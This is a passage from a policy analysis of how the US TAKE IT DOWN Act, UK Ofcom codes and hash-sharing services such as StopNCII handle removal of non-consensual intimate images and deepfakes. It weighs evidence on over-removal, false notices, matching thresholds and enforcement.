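Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the Act gives posters no process for contesting a removal or getting content restored, and sets no penalty for knowingly false requests. The firm also reads the Act as not requiring platforms to verify the claim or the claimant's identity. Another law firm, Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), thinks platforms must determine whether a request is valid, but expects that most, especially smaller ones, will be unable to investigate within 48 hours. Under either reading, deleting the image is easier for a platform than investigating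 the request.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that this creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. She worries most about trans people, sex workers who post consensual images, and political speech that the administration dislikes. President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the Act for himself too. Indicator published Pfefferkorn's comments on the day the 48-hour rule took effect, so she was predicting how people would use the Act.

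A similar argument led France's Constitutional Council to strike down much of the Avia law on 18 June 2020, before it could take effect. The law would have given platforms 24 hours after a notice to remove clearly illegal hateful content, according to the Library of Congress (2020). For terrorist content and CSAM notified by the authorities, the limit was one hour. The Council struck down both deadlines. Breyer published an English translation of the decision in *French law on illegal content online ruled unconstitutional*.

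The Council objected to the 24-hour rule because it concluded that the law's provisions together could only encourage platforms to remove reported content, whether or not it was manifestly illegal. Platforms would have had to check every reported item, however many there were, against a long list of offences, some of which depend on context. The Council considered 24 hours "extremely short" for this. A platform could be fined €250,000 for its first failure, and the law contained no clear exemption, for instance for when many notices arrived at once.

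It objected to the one-hour rule on different grounds. The authorities alone would have decided what was illegal, an appeal would not have suspended their order, and a host could not have obtained a court ruling within the hour.

The Council reasoned about incentives and had no removals to count. Its reasoning applies only partly to the American rule, which covers one kind of content and allows twice as long. Reviewing intimate images takes less legal knowledge than judging incitement or Holocaust denial. But legal knowledge doesn't help a reviewer tell whether the person shown consented, and the American penalties are just as one-sided.

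### How much lawful content platforms remove

For *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), the think tank The Future of Free Speech monitored comments on 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden for two weeks in each country in the summer of 2023. It checked every eight to ten minutes for comments that had disappeared. Of about 1.28 million comments, 43,497 disappeared. Legal experts assessed samples of these under national law and found that between 87.5 and 99.7 per cent were lawful, depending on the country and platform.

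The researchers could not tell whether the platform, the commenter, or the politician or newspaper running the page had deleted a comment. Some of the lawful deleted comments were spam, which platforms have good reason to remove. The experts assessed only deleted comments, so the study can't support its suggestion that over-removal may be a bigger problem than illegal comments staying up.

The highest lawful share, 99.7 per cent, was on German Facebook pages. The think tank suggests that the removal deadlines and heavy fines in German law may have made platforms overcautious. YouTube comments did disappear most often in Germany, but only 0.58 per cent of German Facebook comments disappeared, about half the French rate, which is hard to reconcile with general overcaution. The study also excluded "revenge porn" and CSAM, so it provides little evidence about reviewers of intimate images.

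Copyright notices are closer evidence because they start with a complaint. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) examined a random sample from more than 108 million requests, most of them about Google's web search. Nearly 30 per cent were of questionable validity, and in one case in 25 the targeted page did not match the copyrighted work. TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* reported that Google was acting on 97.5 per cent of requests. If that rate applied to the sample, Google must have honoured at least nine in ten of the questionable requests.

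A "questionable" request is not necessarily false. Some targeted websites that had already closed, where removal harmed nobody. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that notices sent mostly to Google can't represent all takedown requests. Google helped fund the research, but Urban and colleagues state that it did not direct the work or see the results before publication.

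Those web search requests all appeared to be automated, whereas people usually report intimate images by hand. A separate sample, from Google's image search, is closer to manual reporting. In that sample, 70 per cent of requests raised serious questions, but one woman had sent 53 per cent of all the requests, and hers were probably all invalid. Without her requests, the share falls to about 36 per cent. Software could have flagged her by volume alone, leaving human reviewers with fewer and more reliable requests.

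Experiments show that false notices can get lawful content removed. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) describes a 2004 test in which the campaign group Bits of Freedom posted a nineteenth-century political essay through ten Dutch internet providers, then complained that it infringed copyright. Seven removed it, although it was long out of copyright. In a smaller test, a British provider took down a passage by John Stuart Mill without question, but an American one first asked for a declaration under penalty of perjury. Asking for a formal declaration takes little effort and may deter some people who would otherwise lie.

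American copyright law provides a way to contest removals and penalises lying, but people still abuse it. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) reports on a false notice that briefly suppressed an article about a search-optimisation firm. Butler (2026), in *Forget smear campaigns. Politicians now use copyright law to scrub the truth*, accuses politicians of using such notices to remove critical news from search results. Critics say the TAKE IT DOWN Act lacks both safeguards. Adding them would probably help, but not solve the problem.

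Forms open to the public also seem to attract more abuse. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the rate of attempted abuse is ten times as high on YouTube's public copyright form as on tools with limited access. A form for reporting intimate images has to be open to everyone, since anyone can be a victim.

### The reply from the victims' side

The best-documented failure with intimate images is that platforms leave them up, as X did in the 2024 test of its nudity form. No comparable test shows platforms deleting lawful nudes because of false reports, though that may partly reflect what researchers have chosen to study. According to the Stanford list, its own field has the opposite gap, with too little data from people harmed by content that stays up.

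NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, from an American campaign against sexual exploitation, welcomes the Act's enforcement. The case for speed is that a platform can restore a lawful post it removed by mistake, but can't make people forget a fake nude it left up too long. *Hey Platforms*, though critical of the Act, describes victims' fear that anyone who looks them up will find the images, with consequences for their education, work and relationships. Stricter checks on who is reporting would make things harder for victims.

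This argument is strongest for an image that is plainly a sexual deepfake of a private person. It is weaker for a sex worker whose income depends on pictures that a hostile stranger keeps reporting. A system that people distrust does not help victims either. Branum (2025), in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law*, warns that abusive requests threaten both lawful sexual expression and the Act's credibility as a remedy. Branum, who works on free expression at the Center for Democracy & Technology, also wants platforms to let people report without an account and to connect them with support services.

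### Hiding images during review, and appeals

A platform can act quickly and still review carefully if it hides a reported image from everyone as soon as a complete request arrives, then decides whether to delete or restore it. In the example of 1,000 requests, a one-day review would keep 950 abusive images and 50 lawful items hidden for that day. Hiding them wouldn't make the reviewers more accurate, so they would still delete 10 lawful items and restore 19 abusive images.

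Being hidden for a day can still ruin a topical post. If views halve every six hours and interest keeps fading while the post is hidden, a lawful post hidden from its third to its 27th hour loses 66 per cent of its views. That would be enough for someone who wants to bury a news story the day before an election. A platform could limit this abuse by hiding images before human review only when its software identifies them as nude. A false report against an ordinary article would then have no effect until a person had read the article.

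Truong and colleagues describe limits on search, recommendation and engagement as less severe than removal. If a platform stopped recommending a disputed image, most strangers wouldn't see it, but classmates who already had the link still could. Nobody seems to have tested either approach on reported intimate images. Under the American rule, reviewers would also have to finish within 48 hours, unless regulators accepted hiding an image as removing it.

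Appeals can correct some of the remaining mistakes, and the Act doesn't stop platforms from offering them. Microsoft's *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery* promises human review of reported cases and a clear way to appeal. According to Inside Privacy, Federal Trade Commission guidance advises platforms to tell the person who made the request whether they removed the content and, if not, why. An explanation helps a victim whose request failed because it lacked a detail she can supply.

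Appeals are a poor substitute for getting the first decision right, because many posters never appeal. In a 2019 study on the Stanford list, Jon Penney surveyed 1,296 people about hypothetical copyright takedowns, and only 34 per cent said they would challenge one they thought was wrong. Women were less willing than men. If posters of lawful content behaved the same way and every appeal succeeded, a platform that removed all 50 lawful items would restore 17 and keep 33 down. With the review, it would restore about three of the 10 lawful items it removed and keep seven down.

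People may be more persistent in practice. In a 2020 French government survey, 58 per cent of people whose uploads had been blocked on copyright grounds challenged the latest decision, and 56 per cent of those challenges succeeded. So only about a third of those blocked got their content back, and the survey can't show how many of the others were blocked wrongly.

An abusive former partner can also appeal the removal of an intimate image by claiming that the woman consented. The reviewer then has two conflicting statements and cannot tell from the picture which is true. Keeping the image down until the poster produces evidence of consent protects the woman, but a performer who works under a stage name might have to reveal her legal identity to get her own pictures restored.

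Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran an experiment, also on the Stanford list, in which posters could appeal a removal to an outside body by paying a deposit, which the platform had to refund if they won. The results suggested that this would discourage blanket removal and increase the number of correct decisions. For intimate images, appeals would also expose the picture to more strangers.

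## Matching and blocking copies with shared hashes

Once a platform has a hash of an abusive image, it can block the next copy during upload, so that copy spends no time online and nobody has to find or report it. Faster reviewers can't achieve this because they start work only after a report.

Software computes a hash from the original file. The person depicted, a hotline or a platform then adds the hash to a shared list. Each participating platform hashes the pictures its users upload and compares them with the list. If two hashes match, the platform blocks the upload or sends it to a moderator. The platform can also check the files already on its servers, which may reveal old copies that nobody has reported.

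### Exact and perceptual hashes

An exact, or cryptographic, hash matches only an identical file. SHA-256, a common one, turns any file into a string of 256 ones and zeros. Changing one pixel flips about half of them, so the hash of a slightly altered copy is no more similar to the original's than the hash of an unrelated image is. False matches are practically impossible, but the method misses any copy that an app has compressed.

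A perceptual hash stays similar when the picture changes slightly. PDQ, a perceptual hash that Facebook released as open-source software in 2019, has 256 bits. The software converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it to a 64-by-64 grid, and describes its broad patterns of light and dark with 256 numbers. Each number above the median becomes a 1 and the rest become 0s. PDQ also gives the picture a quality score, because an image with little detail, such as a blank wall, produces an unreliable hash.

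Software compares two hashes by counting the positions where they differ, a number called the distance. The short codes 10110010 and 10010011 differ in the third and eighth positions, so their distance is 2. Under PDQ's published guidance, two pictures match if the distance between their hashes is 31 or less, so at least 225 of the 256 bits agree.

If every bit were a coin toss, two unrelated pictures would differ in 128 bits on average, and the chance of a distance of 31 or less would be about one in 10³⁷. Hashes of real photographs are less random than that, so false matches come mainly from pictures that look alike. A likely example is another shot from the same session, which the woman in it may have published herself.

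Suppose a platform compares the hashes of ten uploads with the hash of one abusive image. Six uploads are copies, some altered, with hashes at distances of 0, 6, 14, 27, 44 and 90 from the original's. The other four are different pictures, at distances of 38, 58, 118 and 131.

| Largest distance counted as a match | Copies caught | Copies missed | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
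| 31 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 50 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

Almost none of the uploads to a real platform are copies of listed images, so even a tiny rate of false matches matters. Suppose users upload 10 million pictures a day, 1,000 of which are copies of listed images. A strict threshold that catches 90 per cent of the copies and wrongly matches one in a million other pictures produces 900 correct matches and 10 false ones. A looser threshold that catches 95 per cent but wrongly matches one in 10,000 produces 950 correct matches and about 1,000 false ones.

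If the platform removed every match automatically, the looser threshold would remove nearly 1,000 more innocent pictures a day to catch 50 more copies. The same threshold might be quite reasonable if moderators checked the matches first. A moderator at a major platform was once estimated to handle 600 to 800 reports a day, and at that rate about three people could review all 1,950.

### What blocking at upload achieved after Christchurch

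The best-known test of blocking at upload involved a real video. On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. According to Facebook, fewer than 200 people watched live, and the original video had about 4,000 views before the company removed it. The first user report arrived 12 minutes after the stream ended.

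Other people then uploaded copies. Facebook reported removing about 1.5 million in the first 24 hours, including more than 1.2 million that it blocked at upload. The other 300,000 or so were posted before Facebook removed them. Even if each had only ten views, together they would have had 3 million, or 750 times as many as the original. Removing the original sooner would have helped mostly if it had stopped people from saving the video.

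The true share of copies blocked on the first day must have been lower than four in five, because the 1.5 million excludes copies that Facebook never found. The company identified more than 800 visually distinct versions and had to add new hashes as they appeared. Police and journalists all over the world were also looking for the same video, an advantage that a platform rarely has with a deepfake of a private person.

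### Who runs the shared lists

Adults can use StopNCII.org, which the British charity SWGfL launched in 2021. The student would select the fake on her phone, which would compute the hash. The image never leaves her possession, as SWGfL's chief executive explains in an announcement by Ofcom (2026). StopNCII sends the hash to participating companies, which by 2025 included Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Reddit and Microsoft's Bing.

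Take It Down, run by the American National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), does the same for people who were under 18 in the image. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records more than 130,000 submissions in 2025, covering over 273,000 images and videos. When the service opened in 2023, NCMEC listed Facebook, Instagram, Pornhub, OnlyFans and the social app Yubo as participants.

The CSAM lists are older and work differently, because trained staff look at each image before they share its hash.

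| List | Who supplies the images or hashes | Who checks the image before sharing the hash | Size or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| StopNCII | Adults depicted | Nobody | Bing had acted on 268,899 images by August 2024 |
| Take It Down | People depicted when under 18 | Nobody | 273,000 files in 2025 |
| NCMEC's CSAM list | Mainly company reports | NCMEC analysts, at least three times | 12.1 million hashes, shared with 78 companies |
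| IWF Hash List | IWF analysts and British police data | IWF assessors | 3.2 million hashes, with 54 subscribing members |

The last two rows give totals for the end of 2025. The IWF added 317,101 of its hashes that year, according to its *All-time hash data*.

These figures mostly measure what goes into the lists rather than how many uploads the lists stopped, which would be more useful. Bing's figure comes closest, but it counts pictures that Microsoft kept out of search results, and the pages may have stayed online. The Tech Coalition's *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025* (2026) reports more than 350,000 enforcement actions through Lantern, a programme in which companies share warnings about child abuse. Those actions cover accounts and web addresses as well as content, so they can't be used as a count of matches.

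A person also needs the file to make a hash. Someone whose former partner posts her selfie probably still has the original, but someone shown in a deepfake has no copy unless she gets one from where its maker put it. An adult can save a copy from the post. A child shouldn't, because NCMEC tells users of Take It Down not to download an image in order to submit it. It tells them to use the device that took the original, and for a deepfake there is no such device. In Britain, a child can use Report Remove instead, and IWF analysts create the hash if the image qualifies as CSAM.

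### What the lists miss

A list can't contain the hash of a newly made fake, though perceptual hashes may sometimes catch one anyway. A nudify app that changes only the clothes leaves the pose and background alone, so a new fake could have a similar hash to an earlier fake made from the same photo. But the innocent profile photo might also match, and the platform could block it.

Known copies still make up a large share of reported CSAM. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, of which 13.9 million were unique, so more than half were repeats. Pictures of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Synthetic images are a small part of this so far. NCMEC has labelled about 158,000 AI-made files since 2023, and even if all of them were on its hash list, they would make up 1.3 per cent of the hashes.

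Any change to a file prevents an exact hash from matching it. A perceptual hash can still match a copy with small changes, but any threshold will miss some altered copies. A platform can add the hash of each altered version, as Facebook did after Christchurch, but only after someone finds that version.

When a service encrypts messages end to end, its servers can't read the pictures and so can't hash them. NCMEC warns that Take It Down doesn't work on encrypted platforms. Mortimer reports in *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025* that private channels made up 19.6 per cent of the places where clients' images had appeared. SWGfL also runs this British helpline. The share is probably higher for deepfakes in schools, which often start in group chats.

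Some services don't use shared hashes. General pornography sites were the most common location in the helpline's cases, at 26.8 per cent. Some of these sites use StopNCII, but one that already ignores copyright notices has little reason to join. More than 2,000 companies have registered to send reports to NCMEC, but only 78 receive its CSAM hashes. Some of the others may use the IWF's list or handle few images.

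### How a wrong entry spreads

Nobody at StopNCII sees the images, so somebody could submit the hash of a lawful picture. A politician might hash an embarrassing news photograph. If 20 platforms removed every match automatically, one false entry would remove the photograph from all 20, and the newspaper would have to appeal to each.

Having analysts check each image first, as NCMEC and the IWF do, largely prevents this. But it takes time, and the person depicted has to let a stranger look at the picture. People who use StopNCII avoid both, but each platform then has to do its own checking when a match turns up, which duplicates work.

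A correct entry can also lead to a wrong removal. CSAM is illegal whoever posts it, so a match with a verified hash is almost enough on its own to justify removal. With an adult's nude photo, the platform still has to judge whether the person shown consented to the post. If a woman submits the hash of a picture from her own subscription page to stop stolen copies, a platform that removes every match will also delete her original post.

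### Whether hash sharing shortens time online

Nobody seems to have measured how hash matching affects takedown time for intimate images. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) concludes that the evidence suggests hash matching is effective at detecting these images, and Ofcom expects wider use to reduce how many people share and see. That expectation is reasonable, but it and the evidence concern detection and volume rather than takedown time. SWGfL's *Government Includes NCII Register in the Crime and Policing Bill Amendments* calls the approach proven, but SWGfL runs StopNCII and so is not a neutral source.

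The removal figures that the same organisations publish measure how images come down after someone reports them. The images NCMEC reported came down after an average of 2.6 days in 2025, a year in which its staff sent companies more than 172,000 notices about particular files. The Revenge Porn Helpline has had over 94 per cent of the images in its 2025 casework removed, also by reporting them. Mortimer describes the same pictures spreading across many sites and needing repeated reports, which suggests that matching was not yet stopping them.

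Average removal times could rise as matching improves, because blocked uploads aren't counted and the copies that get through may be harder to find. Suppose people try to post 100 copies of an image and, without matching, each stays up for six days, for a total of 600 days of exposure. If matching blocks 80 copies and the other 20 stay up for ten days each, total exposure falls to 200 days, but the average time online rises from six days to ten.

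A better study would follow the same set of hashed images across several services and count the copies on each service before and after it joined StopNCII. This may soon be possible in Britain, where the regulator is pushing many services to join within a few months of each other.

### Ofcom's rules for intimate images and CSAM

Ofcom decided in May 2026 to recommend hash matching for intimate images, and the measure took effect on 30 September. A service may choose another method but must prove that it works equally well. Companies that break their legal duties face fines of up to 10 per cent of global revenue.

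Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) applies the measure to services where users can share images or videos and where the risk of intimate image abuse is high, provided that the service

- exists mainly to host or spread pornography,
- has more than 700,000 monthly users in the United Kingdom, or
- stores and shares files.

The measure also covers services with more than seven million monthly UK users if their risk is medium. It does not cover small general forums, even if their risk is high.

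The code requires platforms to check existing content within a "reasonable time", and new content before British users can see it or as soon as practicable afterwards. So it does not require platforms to block content at upload, and it sets no limit in hours. It also covers only publicly shared content, so a fake in a closed group chat is out of scope, although Ofcom has named messaging services and pornography sites as a focus of its enforcement.

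The code asks for perceptual matching, but a platform may use exact hashes for videos if its list has no perceptual ones. Altered copies of a deepfake video could then go undetected. Ofcom sets no numerical threshold for matching, for PDQ or any other algorithm. Each platform must balance catching copies against avoiding false matches, record how it did so, and review the balance at least every six months.

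Several safeguards deal with wrong entries. A platform must review the picture the first time an upload matches an unverified hash, such as one from StopNCII, and again if it changes its threshold. After that, it may remove matches automatically if it trusts the results, though people must still check an appropriate proportion. If the platform finds that a hash belongs to a lawful image, it must take reasonable steps to get the hash off the list. In the news photograph example, each of the 20 platforms should catch the false entry at its first match if its reviewer recognises the picture as news.

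Early results are mixed. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) reports that Ofcom had been in contact with 25 high-risk services by 26 October. Several were adding StopNCII's system, and several had blocked British visitors instead. Blocking visitors keeps the image from most people in Britain, which may be what matters most to a British student, but leaves it online for everyone else. Ofcom opened its first two investigations under the programme that day. It has not named the two services under investigation, which Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* describes as an image host and a content-sharing service.

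Ofcom's codes already called for some services to use hash matching for CSAM. On 16 November 2026 the government laid stronger measures before Parliament that extend this matching to pornography sites. According to the UK government's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), other platforms will also have to match terrorist content. The measures were not yet in force in early December. The intimate-image measure took effect four months after it was laid before Parliament, and at the same pace these would take effect in March 2027.

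The Internet Watch Foundation, quoted in the same announcement, welcomes a further duty to take steps against CSAM that is not on any list. For synthetic images, this duty may matter more than the wider matching.

### A national list and the promise of reporting once

Even if every large platform used StopNCII, the student would have to make a hash herself and hope that each company acted on it. In *Tech firms will have to take down abusive images within 48 hours*, the UK government sets a more ambitious goal. A victim would report an image once, several platforms would remove it together, and software would delete every new upload.

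The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which also gives platforms 48 hours to remove a reported image, requires ministers first to designate an organisation to tell internet companies which intimate images it has verified as abusive. They intend to choose the Revenge Porn Helpline, which already does this work without legal backing. After studying the technical requirements, ministers may then create a full register by regulation and require companies to send it hashes.

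Mortimer's report says the Act requires these images to be hashed and the hashes shared. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* says only that ministers will have the power to require hash sharing. Until they use that power, the law doesn't guarantee that one report of an image will reach every platform.

Verification could also help with websites that ignore takedown requests. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) explains that British internet providers feel unable to block adult intimate images, partly because net neutrality law limits their power to block lawful traffic and partly because they can't judge whether the person pictured consented. A register would let them rely on someone else's judgement. However, a provider usually can't see which pictures an encrypted web page contains, so it would probably have to block the whole site. That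 may be acceptable for a site devoted to abuse, but it is drastic for a general forum where only one image is at issue.

SWGfL supports the register but wants to know who will oversee it and what will happen to sites that don't comply. The speed of verification will matter too, because if the helpline takes three days to confirm an image, the register offers no protection while a post on a fast-moving feed is getting most of its views. Sharing an unverified hash immediately and marking it as verified later would avoid that wait, but platforms would have to do more reviews.

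The promise to the student would also be narrower than it sounds, because she would need to report once for each new fake.

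## The 48-hour removal rule in the United States

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) has a criminal part and a part for platforms. The criminal part punishes people who publish intimate images of others without consent or threaten to do so, and it took effect when President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025. Section 3, the part for platforms, sets the 48-hour removal deadline. Platforms had a year to prepare before the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the U.S. consumer protection agency, began enforcing it.

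### Which services have to comply

Section 3 applies to websites, apps and other online services that serve the public and exist mainly for users to post or exchange content. It also applies to any public site that regularly publishes or hosts non-consensual intimate images as part of its business. There is no minimum size, so a forum with 500 members has the same 48-hour deadline as Facebook. Non-profit organisations must also comply, although the FTC usually has no power over them.

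Congress exempted broadband providers and email from the rule. It also exempted sites that mainly carry material chosen by the operator and offer comments or chat only as an extra. This second exemption probably covers most newspapers and film-streaming services, but a site that regularly deals in non-consensual images can't use it.

It is not always clear which services the Act covers. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, in *TAKE IT DOWN Act: How to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*, read the Act as applying to each service separately, so a company may have to comply for one service even if its main business isn't covered. The law firm ZwillGen thinks collaboration tools and hosting services could also be covered, depending on how the FTC interprets the Act. Google Search accepts removal requests for sexual images, but the Act may not require it to meet the 48-hour deadline because it mainly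 links to other people's pages.

Section 3 seems much more likely to cover deepfakes than to exclude them, and the FTC reads it that way in its guidance for businesses. The section mentions only "intimate visual depictions", but the Act defines "digital forgeries", meaning fakes that a reasonable person couldn't tell from a real picture, as a kind of intimate visual depiction. The Act's full name also refers to "Technological Deepfakes". The argument for exclusion is that the criminal part has separate offences for intimate visual depictions and digital forgeries, and courts usually assume that lawmakers who use two terms mean two different things, as the Congressional Research Service points out in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025).

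A platform could argue that section 3 doesn't cover a crude fake or one with a visible "made with AI" label. A reasonable viewer could tell such a fake from a photograph, so it may not count as a digital forgery.

### What starts and stops the clock

The person depicted, or somebody she authorises, must make the request in writing. The request needs only a signature, contact details, the image's location and a good-faith statement that she did not consent, including any relevant facts. She doesn't need an account on the platform.

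The platform must then remove the image "as soon as possible" and within 48 hours. The Act makes no exception for nights or weekends. A platform that could remove an image in an hour but always waited until the 47th hour would arguably break the law, although the FTC might find the violation hard to prove.

The 48-hour clock starts only when a platform receives a valid request through the process it set up for removal requests, so a report through the ordinary reporting menu may not count. The Act also does not specify how much checking a platform may do before it accepts a request as valid. ZwillGen says that what triggers the duty to remove content is perhaps the most significant unanswered question.

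Suppose the student sends her request at 8 pm on a Friday but pastes the wrong link. The platform replies at 10 am on Monday, and she sends the right link at noon. If the 48 hours start with the corrected request, the platform has until noon on Wednesday, 112 hours after she first wrote. The Act does not require the platform to point out the mistake sooner. The FTC recommends giving every request a tracking number, which would at least help her prove when she first wrote.

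Blocking access to an image without removing it may not satisfy the 48-hour rule. Congress protected platforms from lawsuits over both "disabling of access to" and "removal of" an image, but the 48-hour duty mentions only removal. If a court gave the two terms different meanings, a platform that only blocked the image for American visitors would still be in breach.

A platform breaks the rule if it fails to "reasonably comply", which leaves some room for honest accidents. A platform that normally acts within a day but takes 50 hours during a system failure could probably defend itself.

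### Copies and mistaken removals

Within the same 48 hours, the platform must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The law firm Orrick notes in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) that what counts as reasonable is unclear. The FTC tells people they don't need to report duplicates, but a cropped copy or a screenshot is not strictly identical.

Suppose nine other accounts on the platform have posted the student's fake, four using the same file and five using screenshots. An exact-hash search would find the four, and the platform could claim to have complied while the other five stayed up. A perceptual hash would probably find more. Orrick suggests that companies consider perceptual hashing, but the Act doesn't mention hashes.

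If someone uploads the same file a week later, the student will probably have to send a new request, because the Act doesn't expressly require platforms to block future uploads. The FTC asks platforms only to consider hashing the images they remove and sharing the hashes with StopNCII or, for minors, NCMEC's Take It Down service.

The Act gives platforms immunity from any claim over good-faith removals, so a performer who lost income through a mistaken removal would struggle to sue. A platform that wrongly refuses a request after a careful review does not get this immunity.

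### One deepfake in three places

Suppose the classmate posts the fake of the student on a large American social media platform, in a group chat and on a foreign pornography forum. At 9 am on Monday, the student sends a complete removal request to each company.

The social media platform has until 9 am on Wednesday to delete the post and look for identical copies. If it does nothing, she can complain to the FTC, but section 3 gives her no right to sue the platform herself. The FTC tells people that only platforms can remove images, so a complaint might lead to a penalty months later while the picture stays online.

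Her position is weaker with the group chat. The FTC treats messaging services as covered, but section 3 applies only to images "published" on a platform, and the Act doesn't define that word. According to the Congressional Research Service, a court might decide that sending a picture to one person isn't publishing it. At least one federal court has taken a broader view of Twitter's direct messages, though under a different law. A chat with 30 classmates is closer to publication than a message to one friend. If the chat is end-to-end encrypted, the company may be unable to find or delete the picture. The Act has no exemption or instructions for encrypted services.

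Nothing in section 3 limits it to American companies, so the foreign forum probably has the same legal duty, but the FTC may be unable to identify the operator or collect a penalty. Website A, one of the sites in Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's study, has no formal way to request removal. Its records point to infrastructure in Belize, and its web addresses are registered to various companies through several registrars. The Act doesn't let the FTC order internet providers to block such a site, so the student may have to settle for removing the page from search results.

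It is also unclear whether she could use the rule from outside the United States. The Act doesn't mention nationality or residence, but X's *US Take It Down Act* help page offers users in the US the form for people without an account.

### Enforcement by the FTC

On 11 May 2026, eight days before the deadline, the FTC sent letters to at least 15 companies, according to Orrick. The FTC (2026) names Meta, TikTok, X, Snapchat, Reddit, Pinterest, Discord, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, the dating companies Match Group and Bumble, the blog host Automattic and the photo host SmugMug. None of these is mainly a pornography company, although general pornography sites are the most common location in the Revenge Porn Helpline's cases.

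In the letters, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told platforms to make requests easy to submit and to give each one an identifying number. A law-firm alert, *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, describes these points as going beyond the plain text of the Act. Companies may follow the advice to stay on good terms with the FTC, but the agency probably could not fine one simply for not numbering requests.

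On 19 May the FTC opened a website for complaints about platforms that miss the deadline or have no working request process. The person depicted can complain, as can a parent or anyone with her permission. Each report can include up to five images if they are all on the same platform.

The next day, the FTC sent warnings to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. In its letter (2026), the FTC told each operator that its site appeared to be a covered platform without a removal process, and asked the operator to contact the agency within 48 hours. The letter was not a formal finding that the operator had broken the law. According to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026), the FTC did not publicly name the companies, so outsiders can't easily check whether they changed anything.

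Even full compliance might not reduce the number of fakes much. Section 3 requires these sites to accept removal requests, but it doesn't ban their tools. An operator could add a removal request form and go on selling fake nudes that its customers post elsewhere.

The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, but the Act doesn't specify whether violations are counted by request, image or day of delay, which could greatly change the total.

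As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have announced a fine or lawsuit under section 3, or published how many complaints it has received. In late September, it was still encouraging people to report platforms, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Agencies often investigate for months without announcing it, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence of either compliance by platforms or inaction by the FTC.

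If the FTC sued a platform, the platform could argue that Section 230 still shields it from claims over users' posts, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't address how the two laws interact. The FTC could reply that Congress implicitly made an exception to Section 230. The Congressional Research Service considers both arguments possible.

A platform could also argue that the removal duty violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The highest courts of six states have upheld laws against publishing intimate images without consent. Those decisions help the government defend the criminal part of the Act, but they help less with section 3 because the state laws have no comparable removal procedure, which is their main difference from the federal law.

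In July 2026, Grok's maker, xAI, sued to block a Minnesota law against nudification technology. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns the technology but considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. The case doesn't test the 48-hour rule, and banning a tool raises different questions from requiring the removal of a particular picture.

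Criminal prosecutors have more public results under the Take It Down Act than the FTC does. Orrick reports that federal prosecutors in New York had announced two arrests under the Act by mid-June 2026. In September, James Strahler received 15 years in the first sentencing under the Act, for crimes involving real and AI-generated sexual images and violent threats against numerous victims (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The Act's maximum is two years for an offence against an adult and three for one against a minor, so the sentence must reflect other crimes, several counts, or both. Long sentences may deter some people from posting, but they don't make platforms respond faster.

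### Whether platforms respond faster

Nobody seems to have measured response times on the same platforms before and after 19 May 2026, so there is no direct evidence that the Act has shortened them.

The available evidence is mostly about procedures. For example, Indicator found reporting options on nearly all the services it checked around the deadline. X promises to remove violating images after a valid report under the Act, but that promise doesn't show how often X removes them or how long removal takes.

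Large platforms are likely to improve somewhat, because ignoring these requests now carries a financial risk. Websites that have long ignored copyright notices are less likely to improve, since those notices were legally binding too.

The improvement will be hard to measure. The Act doesn't require platforms to publish removal times, so any figures they release will be voluntary. Platforms also had a year's notice of the deadline, and some may have sped up removals before it took effect. A comparison of April with June 2026 would miss that part of the Act's effect.

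Complaints to the FTC are a poor substitute for data on missed deadlines, because their number also depends on the share of affected people who complain. Suppose a platform misses the deadline for 500 requests in one month and 5 per cent of the people affected complain, so the FTC receives 25 complaints. If the platform then halves its failures to 250 but publicity raises the share who complain to 20 per cent, complaints double to 50.

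A platform could also shorten its recorded removal times by moving reviewers from ordinary nudity reports to requests under the Act. People who file ordinary reports would then wait longer.

### Posting after MrDeepfakes closed

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied whether the Act's passage reduced the posting of sexual deepfakes, not how quickly platforms remove them. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025, after Trump had indicated he would sign it. The website MrDeepfakes closed on 5 May. The researchers followed three other sites for 48 weeks, including 23 after the vote.

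Website A is a large forum for sexual images, with a deepfake section limited to adults who count as famous under its rules. Website B lets users tag pictures as "AI-generated", "Fakes" or "Celebrities". The researchers withheld both names to avoid sending the sites more visitors. The third site was 4chan, where they studied a board for adult requests. They read the text of 1,000 opening posts and found that 86.1 per cent asked for a sexual deepfake. Most targets seemed to be private people, often the users' girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

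To estimate how much people would have posted without the vote and the closure, the researchers built a synthetic control for each deepfake section. This is a weighted average of other pornographic sections on the same site:

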